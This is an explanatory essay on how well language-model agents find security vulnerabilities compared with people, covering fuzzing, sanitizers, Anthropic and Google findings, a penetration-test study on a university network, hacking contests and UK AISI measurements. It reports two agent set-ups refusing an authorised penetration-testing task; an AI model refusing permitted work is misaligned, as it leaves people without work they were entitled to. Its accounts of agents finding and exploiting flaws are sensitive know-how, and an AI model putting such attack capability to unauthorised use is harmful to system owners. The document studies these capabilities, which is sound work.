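# Whether language models find security vulnerabilities better than most people, and what that says about the "stochastic parrot"

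## What a security vulnerability is and how people and programs look for one

A security vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owners meant to prevent, such as showing one customer's messages to another or giving a stranger control of a computer. People have looked for these flaws for decades by reading code and building tools to test it. In 2026, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, found thousands of them in widely used software, and some experienced researchers said the models had become better than them at finding vulnerabilities. Critics have long called these models "autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability. Whether these results count against that description depends partly on what finding vulnerabilities involves and how the models do it.

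### Bugs, vulnerabilities and their labels

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance, but a bug is also a vulnerability if someone can use it to do harm. The entry *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen official definitions. One of them covers any bug or weakness that could lead to a failure of confidentiality (the wrong people see the data), integrity (someone alters it) or availability (the system stops working).

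A program that asks for a name might reserve 64 bytes of memory for the answer, enough for about 64 letters, and then copy in whatever it receives, however long. If the name has 200 letters, the last 136 overwrite whatever the program kept in the memory next to the reserved space. The US non-profit MITRE lists this mistake in its catalogue of software weaknesses as *CWE-120*, "classic buffer overflow". The program usually crashes. In worse cases, the overwritten memory helped control what the program does next, and an attacker who chooses the extra letters carefully can make the computer run the attacker's own instructions.

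Checking the length before copying would prevent all this. Some programming languages, such as Java, do this automatically, but C and C++, the languages most operating systems and web browsers are written in, do not.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it. It can be trivial or serious, because the term describes only who knows about the flaw. Once a flaw becomes public, it usually gets a CVE ID, a catalogue number for that specific vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, the number lets different parties discuss a flaw and know they mean the same one.

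The severity of a vulnerability is commonly scored on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score of 7.0 or more counts as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that the score does not measure risk. A critical flaw in a program that hardly anyone runs may endanger nobody. The database also uses worst-case scores where facts are missing, so a flaw that a vendor announces without any details gets a 10. Counts of "critical" vulnerabilities therefore need some care to interpret, whether people or programs found the flaws.

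### Reading, scanning and fuzzing

The simplest way to find a vulnerability is to read the code. A good reader knows what the program is for, so they can notice a missing step as well as a wrong one. But people read slowly, and large programs have millions of lines. According to MITRE, manual analysis can find a buffer overflow but may not cover enough of the code in the time available. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) suggest manual review for small, risky pieces of code, typically of fewer than 100 lines, in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*.

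In static analysis, a program examines code without running it. The simplest scanners look for functions known to cause vulnerabilities. More elaborate ones trace where a value comes from and where it ends up. Scanners easily catch the unchecked copy of a name, because methods for detecting buffer errors are more mature than those for most other weaknesses. Black and colleagues note that scanners do much worse on access control, login procedures and the misuse of cryptography. Scanners also raise false alarms. One may warn about the copy even though another part of the program has already rejected every name over 64 letters, and a person then has to work out that the warning is harmless.

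A fuzzer instead runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The method goes back to 1988, when Miller, Fredriksen and So sent random characters to the standard utility programs of the UNIX operating system. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* reports that they crashed between 25% and 33% of the utilities on every version they tested. *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a later account, gives the sample as 88 programs on six versions.

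Purely random input often misses much of a program's code. In an example from Black and colleagues, a program with a date field rejects nearly every random string immediately, and even inputs that look like real dates may never reach the code that handles leap centuries. Many modern fuzzers therefore record which parts of the code each input reaches and keep varying the inputs that reach new parts. Such a fuzzer should find the overlong name quickly, unless the input must first pass a check that generated inputs rarely pass before the program makes the copy.

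A fuzzer also needs a "harness", a piece of code that delivers the inputs to the program, and any part of the program that no harness reaches goes untested. (With language models the same word has a wider meaning, which comes up below.)

### Which flaws a machine can confirm

Finding a vulnerability by generating inputs also requires a way to tell a harmful run from a harmless one. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, calls the program that does this a "bug oracle". An oracle that only watches for crashes is crude and can miss bugs, since a name that is two letters too long may overwrite something unimportant while the program keeps running.

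A sanitizer is a tool that detects illegal memory use while a program runs, whether or not the program crashes. The design that Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, published in 2012 works in three steps:

- The tool places guard zones, usually of 32 bytes or more, around each reserved piece of memory. The program has no legitimate reason to touch them.
- It keeps a map of the memory, with one byte of map for every eight bytes of memory. A zero means that the program may use all eight bytes, a number from 1 to 7 that it may use only the first so many, and a negative number that it may use none.
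- It adds a check of the map before the program's reads and writes.

In the example, the map marks the 64 bytes for the name with eight zeros. The 65th letter would fall in a guard zone, which the map marks with a negative number, so the program stops and reports the exact location.

A sanitizer report comes close to mechanical proof of an error. Serebryany and colleagues state that the tool has no false positives, and that they fixed the few kinds they met during development. It can still miss errors, such as a write that jumps over the guard zone into another valid piece of memory, so a clean run does not show that a program is sound. Someone also still has to judge how much an attacker could do with a reported error.

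Suppose an online shop numbers its invoices, and any customer can open any invoice by typing in its number. The code runs exactly as its author wrote it, with no memory error or crash. This is a flaw only because it breaks the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, and that rule may appear nowhere in the code. A program can test for the flaw once someone who knows the rule has written it down. Black and colleagues' list of questions for human reviewers includes whether only authorized users can reach sensitive data.

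This difference has shaped the evidence on language models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work for the AI company Anthropic, describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* what the company's model found in real software. They concentrate on memory flaws, partly because these are particularly easy to verify. That makes the finds more believable. But this focus also makes them weaker evidence about finding flaws that involve invoices and access rules than flaws that involve overlong names.

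### How a language model comes to search for flaws

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network learns from examples, with an algorithm rather than a person adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

Language models are trained mainly to predict the next word. Given a stretch of text, such as part of a novel, a web page or a program, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. If it gave the actual next word probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. The trained model can also write by picking a likely next word, adding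 it to the text and predicting again.

Post-training is any training that follows. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use people's ratings of its replies. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to success. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

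A model on its own only produces text. To search software, it has to work as an agent, which means running in a loop with tools. The software around the model, called the harness, runs that loop. When the model writes a request to open a file or run a program, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and has the model continue. *Agent harnesses*, a page in the software company Modular's handbook, adds that the harness keeps the record of the conversation and decides when to stop. The harness may also divide the work among many copies of the model and check their results. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, from the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that the same model can behave very differently with different prompts, tools and memory. A test result therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

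A human researcher would recognize the way an agent searches. Carlini and colleagues describe an agent that reads the code, forms hypotheses about where a flaw might be, and runs the program to confirm or reject them, repeating these steps as needed. At the end, it either reports a flaw with the steps to reproduce it or reports that it found none. In the program that asks for a name, an agent could notice that nothing limits the name's length, try a long name, and see whether the sanitizer reports an error. Running the program matters a great deal because it can expose a wrong guess before anyone has to read a report.

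### From 2023 to 2026

Language models were first used in this work to assist older tools. In August 2023, the Google team that runs fuzzers on open-source software announced that it was using models to improve them (Google, 2024). The models helped write the code that connects a fuzzer to a program, and the fuzzer still did the searching. In June 2024, Google announced Project Naptime, a framework meant to let a model work more like a human security researcher (ITPro, *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*). That November, Bruce Schneier, who has followed computer security for decades, wrote in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* that AIs "aren't very good at it yet, but they're getting better" (Schneier, 2024). This was his impression, and he offered only anecdotes to support it.

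By then, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had already found an unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine that many programs use. The agent, built on Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro, discovered it in early October 2024. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's vulnerability research team, believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding such a flaw in widely used software. The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. It found a function that mishandled a special value of −1 in a field that otherwise held a column number. As a result, the program could write just before the start of a reserved piece of memory, rather than past its end as with the overlong name. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before any official release contained it.

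Existing fuzzing had missed the flaw, and another 150 hours of processor time did not find it. But one of the usual fuzzing set-ups left out the affected component, and another used an older version without the flaw. The fuzzer in the rerun was also poorly suited to database queries, because programs reject most randomly generated queries as malformed. Google Project Zero concluded that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective.

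In 2025 an AI agent finished ahead of at least 95% of the teams in a big security contest, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in code that fuzzers had tested for years. Schneier (2026) called the news "amazing" in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days*. Some of his readers called it hype, and one complained that Anthropic had given details of only three flaws out of hundreds. Two months later Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands more, nearly all of them still unpatched and therefore secret.

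*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that specializes in JavaScript engines, the parts of browsers that run the code in web pages. Between April and September 2026, both systems searched new code in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and Fuzzilli found 37. Groß calls that roughly a tie and recommends using both, since each finds flaws the other misses.

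A fuzzer works differently from a person, so a language model that ties with a fuzzer may still be better or worse than most people at finding vulnerabilities. If language models are better than most people, a further question is what that implies about what these systems are.

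## What "better than most humans" can mean

The claim that language models find vulnerabilities better than most humans can be nearly trivial or very bold, depending on which humans and which task it refers to, how much time and money each side gets, and how the result is measured.

"Most humans" could mean most people alive, who cannot read code, most programmers, or most of the people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Even professionals vary a lot. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, by Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, divides them into apprentices, who run ready-made tools, journeymen, who can also adapt a program so that the tools work on it, and masters, who build their own tools. The team advertised for volunteers at US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks, and fifteen people applied. Eight of them had less than a year of hacking experience,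 so a model that beat the typical applicant would have beaten a beginner.

The task matters as much. Finding a flaw is a different job from turning it into a working attack. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found many flaws in the Firefox browser in early 2026 but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Someone who had tested only attacks would have thought Opus 4.6 useless for security work. Tasks also differ in size, from checking one page of code to searching an entire operating system with no hint about where to look.

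People charge by the hour and get tired. A model's cost depends on how much text it reads and writes, and many copies can run at once. Giving each side one hour is therefore a very different contest from giving each side $1,000. The ranking can also reverse depending on whether a tester counts the real flaws, weights them by severity, or deducts points for false reports.

### Four versions of the claim

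Most of what people say on the subject comes down to one of these four claims:

- Better than most people: given the same software and the same number of hours, the model finds more real flaws than a randomly chosen adult would, more than half the time. A stricter form replaces the adult with a randomly chosen programmer.
- Better than the median professional: rank the people who do this work for a living by how many real flaws they find in the same code in the same time. The model finds more than the person in the middle.
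- Better than the best specialists: the model finds more real flaws than any of the few people who know that kind of software best, again in the same code and the same time.
- More flaws for the money: for a fixed sum, which has to cover checking the reports as well as searching, the model finds more real flaws than people would.

Most adults would find no security flaws, so a model that finds a single real one does better than they do. A model that beats the best specialists also beats the median professional, at least on the same code. The claim about money neither implies the other claims nor follows from them.

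Suppose a thousand pieces of code each contain one flaw. An expert who spends a day on a piece finds its flaw 80% of the time. A model finds it only 30% of the time, but running it on all thousand pieces costs as much as twenty days of the expert's pay. For that money, the expert finds about 16 flaws and the model about 300, though the expert is still more likely to find the flaw in any single piece. If the model also produced 3,000 false reports that each took someone an hour to dismiss, checking them would take more than a year of working days and erase the model's advantage.

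People compared the costs of different ways of finding security flaws long before language models were used for it. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, examines the rewards that Google and Mozilla paid to outsiders who reported flaws in Chrome and Firefox. The programmes compared favourably with the cost of hiring full-time security researchers. This is the right kind of comparison because it measures both options by the cost of finding flaws.

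Comparisons between models and people often lack a measurement of people doing the same task. WordPress is software that runs a large share of the world's websites, and a remote code execution (RCE) flaw lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine. Kues (2026), in *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, reports finding such a flaw in WordPress with $25 of model use. The $500,000 is 20,000 times as much, but it is the price a buyer pays, and nobody knows what a person working without a model would have spent to find the flaw. The $25 also seems to leave out the time of Kues, a professional researcher at Searchlight Cyber. A fair average would include the cost of searches that found nothing.

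### Carlini's comparison with himself

Nicholas Carlini, first author on Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, tested software security for a living before he turned to machine learning. At a conference in early 2026, he said on a slide that the models were better vulnerability researchers than he was. He explained what he meant that March in an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026).

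Carlini said he would beat the model if both had the same amount of time to think about a self-contained piece of code 300 lines long. His wording was tangled, but his next sentence made the meaning clear: "I'm still more intelligent than the model." However, he could not go through every file of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers. A person has to rely on intuition about where to look, whereas the model can look everywhere, and Carlini did not mind if half of its work went into unused code.

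The kernel has tens of millions of lines. At 300 lines an hour, a person would need 100,000 hours, or about fifty years of full-time work, to read 30 million of them. So even when both sides get equal time, who wins depends on how much code there is to search. An expert can read and think about all of a 300-line program, so the result depends on how well each side reasons about the code. But the expert would never get to most of the kernel, so a faster but less perceptive reader can find more vulnerabilities there.

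Carlini's statement therefore supports the claim about money, though he gave no prices and remarked in the same conversation that he does not pay for his own use of the model. He denied that the model was, as of March 2026, better than the best specialists on a small piece of code. He also thought he could probably still choose promising files a little better than the model if he took the time to look at them.

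The comparison with Carlini is very weak evidence about the median professional, because he is far above the median. One of the podcast's hosts, who had worked with him, called Carlini much the better researcher of the two. A model could lose to him on 300 lines of code and still beat most people in the profession. Contests between models and professionals, covered in the next section, test this more directly.

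Carlini works for Anthropic, which sells the models he was praising, and he said it pays him to find bugs partly because it wants to know what its models can do. This is some reason to discount his praise, but not his admission that he would win on 300 lines, which doesn't help his employer. The admission is still a guess, since he described no actual contest and people can overestimate or underestimate their own abilities.

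The guess is also old by the standards of the field, because Carlini was talking about Opus 4.6. Willison reports that in April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Carlini said in a company video that he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life. That describes how many flaws one experienced researcher found with a model's help, but it doesn't show whether he would still win on 300 lines.

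People also find more when they look in more places. Nosco and colleagues split twelve of their volunteers into two teams of six, both of which relied mainly on fuzzers. For four working days, one team worked on two programs, while the other chose freely from about a thousand and moved on whenever a program was difficult. Then the teams swapped methods. All the programs came from an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for devices such as home routers.

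The teams found two to four distinct bugs when they worked in depth, depending on the team and the fuzzing run, and 23 to 49 when they worked broadly. The researchers concede that the two programs were harder than the average of the thousand, and that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two. Their totals are also approximate because they counted bugs with an automatic tool. Still, the same people found roughly ten times as many bugs just by spreading their effort. Much of a model's high count across the Linux kernel may come from the same effect, so it is weak evidence that the model understands any one file better than an expert would.

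The claim about the best specialists could still be true if models found flaws that no person would recognize, but Carlini had seen none by March. He compared the idea with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players partly with moves that no person would have considered. Every flaw that the models had reported made sense to him once he read the explanation. In November 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Kara Sprague still saw some things that people did better. Her company runs programmes that pay hackers for reporting flaws, so it too has an interest in the answer. Mozilla has made a more specific comparison between a model and elite researchers, based on flaws in its own browser.

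### How well people find flaws

To say whether a model beats most programmers, one has to know how well programmers do. The research is thinner than one might expect.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people notice that a program fails to check what users type into it. Most of the 146 participants were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers told participants that the study was about code review and did not mention security.

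Each person was randomly given one of two versions of the change. In one, the program put text from the user directly into a database command, so a user could type something that altered the command. This is a standard textbook flaw called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number. Like the flaw that let any customer open the invoices, this one doesn't cause a crash.

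After the first review, the researchers told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

(The text of the paper gives 18% for those who found the unchecked number at first, but 14 out of 66 is 21%.)

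Some participants who found the flaw only after the warning said they had been checking whether the code was correct and well written, so the first-review figures partly measure what people were paying attention to. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes a follow-up experiment suggesting that instructions to think about security can themselves prompt reviewers to detect flaws. A model in a security test is usually told to look for vulnerabilities, so the fairer comparison is with the totals after the warning, which were 81% for the SQL injection and 32% for the unchecked number.

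With these totals, a model that spotted the unchecked number would have done better than about two thirds of the reviewers, while one that spotted the SQL injection would only have matched the four fifths who also found it. So whether a model is "better than most programmers" can depend on which flaw the tester picks, and a test that uses only textbook flaws cannot show much of an advantage, however good the model is.

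The experiment has other limits. Participants were volunteers, recruited mostly through web forums, social media and the researchers' own contacts. Of the 472 people who opened the study's first page, 146 ended up in the results. Only 76 of them found an ordinary bug that Braz and colleagues had planted to check whether people took the task seriously, so some may not have tried hard. But finding that bug did not predict finding the vulnerability, and years of professional experience made no significant difference. People who often reviewed code did better, as did those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own.

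In an older experiment, researchers paid 30 developers to review a small web application for flaws and told them what to look for. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, and none of the developers found all seven. The Berkeley dissertation, which covers a study of 30 hired reviewers, describes their overall effectiveness as low and the differences between them as large. More experience or education was not associated with better results. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that some simply reported more of whatever looked suspicious.

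One small application is weak evidence for a general rate. But if reviewers vary this much, "better than the median professional" is hard to test, because the result of a contest against three or four professionals may depend more on who took part than on the skill of the profession as a whole. Choosing people with long careers does not solve this, since experience may not make someone good at this task.

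Participants in both experiments were also given the code to read, but reading code is only part of finding a vulnerability. Votipka and others (2018) found that hackers, who examine software after its release, and testers, who examine it before, follow much the same process. As Nosco and colleagues describe it, a searcher gathers information about a program, learns how it works, and identifies the places where outsiders can send it input. The searcher then explores those places, often with tools, and tries to recognize a vulnerability among the results. This description of how people work doesn't include a success rate to compare with a model's.

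Carlini's 300 lines cut out most of the early steps, because the code is self-contained and nobody has to choose where to look or work out how it connects with a million other lines. He said he relies heavily on intuition to choose where to look, so the contest he expected to win leaves out one of an expert's main skills. It also leaves out the model's main advantage, its ability to find vulnerabilities without much of that skill.

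In these studies, the average programmer was fairly poor at finding vulnerabilities, at least those that are not standard textbook examples. The studies did not test any models or a representative sample of security professionals. They make it plausible that a good model beats most programmers, but don't establish whether it beats the median security professional.

### A reporter with two free models

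A recent case offers a direct but informal test for people who do not program at all. Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience at the computer security news site CyberScoop, describes in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he found a vulnerability in six hours using two freely available models. The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress add-on that lets administrators edit files on their websites and is installed on more than 40,000 sites. A third party confirmed the report within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE ID.

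The flaw is a cross-site request forgery. An attacker tricks the browser of a logged-in user, here a site's administrator, into making a change they never intended. A program can prevent this by checking that each request came from one of its own pages.

Otto decided to try the hunt, ruling out abandoned software that nobody uses and software like Linux that thousands of experts already examine. One of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested WordPress add-ons, particularly those that handle files. Otto seems unsure who made the choice, writing "I (We?) settled on WordPress plugins". The models then explained what to install, which part of the code to search and what the results meant. Otto did not know the terms and treated them "like directions on a map".

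The models supplied most of the skill that made the difference. Without them, six hours would hardly have been enough for Otto to learn what the terms meant. Otto supplied the aim, carried out the steps on a computer, and used general knowledge of the security industry to help choose a sensible target. Another patient adult with a laptop could probably have followed the same directions.

A harness can do much of that last part, as it did in the searches Carlini described on Security Cryptography Whatever. Carlini then checked the most serious findings by hand. He used a stronger model than the free ones available to most people, but his searches show that a partner like Otto is not always necessary.

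The target was not especially hard. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57766* (2026) records another cross-site request forgery flaw in WPIDE, published in July 2026, more than four months before Otto's article, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Developers who forgot this kind of check once may well have forgotten it elsewhere. The case is also a single success, so it cannot show how often a beginner with a free model would succeed, and a reporter who found nothing in six hours would have had less to write about.

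The claim that models find vulnerabilities better than most people is true. Someone who cannot read code would almost never find a flaw like this alone, and Otto found one in an afternoon. But this is the weakest of the four claims, because most people cannot read code.

Kues and Otto both used models to look for flaws in WordPress software. Otto found one in an add-on with 40,000 installations, and Kues found one in WordPress itself. Kues had a more powerful model and years of professional experience. Without a test where a beginner and an expert use the same model on the same code, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the person.

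## Models and security professionals on the same tasks

Only a few studies have given models and paid professionals the same targets under similar conditions. The most detailed came out in December 2025 and used models that are now well behind the best. Other evidence comes from hacking contests, a ranking of hackers who report flaws for money, and tests by a British government institute. Most of this evidence concerns breaking into running systems, which takes more than finding flaws and is often done without source code.

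### Ten professionals on a university network

Organizations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a large research university's computer science networks, which connected about 8,000 machines and were in use at the time.

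The researchers found the ten professionals through referrals and professional groups, paid each of them $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work within four days. They also tested six existing combinations of model and harness, and their own harness, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises the work and starts others on particular jobs, and a separate step checks the findings before they are submitted. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

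Each real flaw earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. Someone who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it scored less, so the total measures attacking as well as finding. These were the top seven of the fifteen that reported anything:

| Place | Participant | Reports | Real flaws | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
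| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 13 | 85.8 |
| 5 | Professional | 7 | 7 | 68.4 |
| 6 | Professional | 7 | 7 | 65.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals on this score, but it ranks third by the number of real flaws found. The professionals found between 3 and 13 each, with a median of 6.5, so the mixed version was above the median and the GPT-5 version slightly below it. The GPT-5 version does better by score, beating five professionals, though one of them by only 0.2 points. The winning professional had studied the network from outside before receiving the computer for the test, which probably helped.

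People's reports were false much less often. By the paper's percentages, 69 of their 71 reports (97%) were real, compared with 82% for the mixed version of ARTEMIS and 55% for the GPT-5 version. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

The version that came second used a mix of models and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 for a professional. The paper's abstract mentions the second place alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of the version that used only GPT-5, which came seventh.

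Over ten hours, that is about $66 per real flaw for the mixed version and $30 for the GPT-5 version. A professional who earned $60 an hour and found the group's average of 6.9 flaws would cost $87 per flaw. The GPT-5 version is clearly cheaper, but between five and six hours of extra checking at a professional's wage would cancel the saving. In the study, a team member watched each agent the whole time, ready to stop it, as a precaution because the network was live. A company that did the same would save nothing.

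The agents and the professionals found some different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious one that let them run their own code on Windows machines through a remote-control device with a graphical web page. ARTEMIS, which works through text commands, could not handle the page well. It reported some minor problems with the device and moved on. Working through text commands helped with one server that was so old that modern browsers refused to load its page. The professionals gave up on that server, but both versions of ARTEMIS found the flaw.

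Afterwards Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed. With enough help, it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it could carry out the technical steps but had trouble recognizing where a flaw might be. This report is about finding flaws, so I would count that against the agent.

Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people each. Together they found 49 different flaws, so even the two top finders had found no more than about a quarter of what was there. With results this scattered, a second run could easily produce a different ranking. Lin and colleagues say ten people are too few for a proper statistical test. They add that real penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, and that the university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would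 normally have blocked.

The harness also made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in a research harness called CyAgent. The CyAgent score was lower than every professional's. Three other set-ups found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck early.

This is modest evidence that a good agent could beat the median professional in late 2025, at least in a short test of a network. The GPT-5 version gives some support to the claim about money. Neither version shows anything about the best specialists, since one of the ten recruited professionals still won. The study also provides little evidence about finding flaws in source code, because people got in largely through outdated software and weak passwords. Some of the flaws, however, were mistakes in web application code, such as an SQL injection.

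### Hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, the organizers hide a short piece of text, the "flag", behind a deliberate weakness, and a team scores points by recovering it. The teams know that each puzzle has a solution, whereas someone searching real software may spend a week on code with nothing wrong in it.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, held a contest called "AI vs Humans" with the training company Hack The Box. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) thank five outside teams that designed agents for the contest. Palisade's staff ran other agents, one of which came second among the AI teams.

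The contest had 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper from the team with the best AI entry, reports that the team's agent solved 19 of them. The agent was sixth overall during the first three hours, and then the team paused it. On one puzzle it finished four minutes ahead of a human team.

Several AI teams finished with about the same number of points, so speed decided their order. They solved nearly all the puzzles, so the contest doesn't measure how much harder the puzzles could have been before the teams failed. Ranking teams after three hours also rather favors an agent that works quickly, as with the sixth-place result, because slower human teams could still catch up.

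*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a newer comparison, which ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the puzzles from a live contest. The puzzles were new, so no published solutions could have been in the training data. The best combination scored 4,900 points, which would have put it second among the top ten human teams. Its model time cost $96.32, and the advanced agents needed about a fifth of the human teams' total running time.

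Picking the best of 12 after seeing the scores gives a somewhat better result than a user could expect from choosing one in advance. With weaker models, all the harnesses did about equally badly. Some puzzles that people found hard were easy for the agents, and vice versa, so whether people or agents win can depend on which puzzles are chosen.

Scores on puzzles do not necessarily predict performance on real systems. Lin and colleagues also ran ARTEMIS with GPT-5 on Cybench, a standard collection of such puzzles, and it solved 48.6% of them. CyAgent with the same model solved 45.9%, a difference they put down to chance. But on the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as CyAgent.

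Reverse engineering is closer to finding flaws in source code than breaking into a network is, because it requires working out what a program does. But the contest programs are small and contain deliberate weaknesses. The contests show that agents can beat most entrants, who are a different group from the professionals in the second version of the claim. Finishing second or sixth is, if anything, evidence against the version about the best specialists. The $96 bill gives some support to the claim about money, though nobody has to pay contestants a wage.

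### XBOW and the HackerOne ranking

HackerOne's ranking of hackers reflects the number and severity of the flaws they report through its reward programmes. In 2025 an AI system from the start-up XBOW became the first autonomous system to top the US ranking, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*. TechSpot reported that the system's score was nearly 25% higher than the closest human's.

People helped XBOW's system at the start and end of the process. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, explained in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that someone has to choose a target and give the system its web address, and sometimes login details. The system then works alone until it has findings to report. Staff reviewed these before submission, as HackerOne required for reports from AI. The company employs security experts, and any false report they caught would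 never have reached HackerOne. The ranking therefore compares a company using an AI system with individual hackers.

XBOW also confirmed its model's findings with ordinary programs that always give the same answer for the same input. These programs confirm flaws in websites roughly as a sanitizer confirms memory errors. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes a talk by Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on XBOW, on "good reasons not to trust language models" when they report a vulnerability.

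The number of real flaws behind the ranking is unclear. TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* cites more than 1,000 reports in a few months, while NYU cites 285 vulnerabilities. The figures may come from different dates, or one may count submissions and the other confirmed flaws.

A bigger problem is that the ranking adds up points without accounting for the hours or money spent. Someone who hunts for flaws at weekends competes with a company that can run its system day and night on hundreds of sites. A high total may come mostly from testing more targets, as with the volunteers who spread their effort over a thousand programs.

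In August 2025, XBOW (2025) announced that it would stop competing for the top spot in the ranking, saying it had proved that AI could "perform at the highest level of security research". It also suggested that XBOW takes over routine work so that human testers can concentrate on new kinds of flaws and "the application-specific bugs that matter most". If people are still needed for the flaws that matter most, the ranking did not show that AI performs at the highest level.

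Unlike the flaws in the puzzles, these had not been planted, and companies had reason to care about them. But XBOW tested websites from outside, starting from an address, so reading source code was not the main skill. The system and its staff together reported more flaws than almost any individual hacker did. That would support the claim about money if the costs were known. It does not establish that XBOW would find more than the median professional on the same site in the same hours.

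### Tasks measured in expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the longest series of results. It usually does not have people compete with models. Instead, it describes the difficulty of each task by how long an expert would need, as set out in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

1. Every task gets a time. For just over a third of them, AISI timed human experts. For the rest, experts estimated how long the work would take.
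2. The model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each, a token being a word or part of a word.
3. From the success rates on short and long tasks, AISI estimates the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold per year. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

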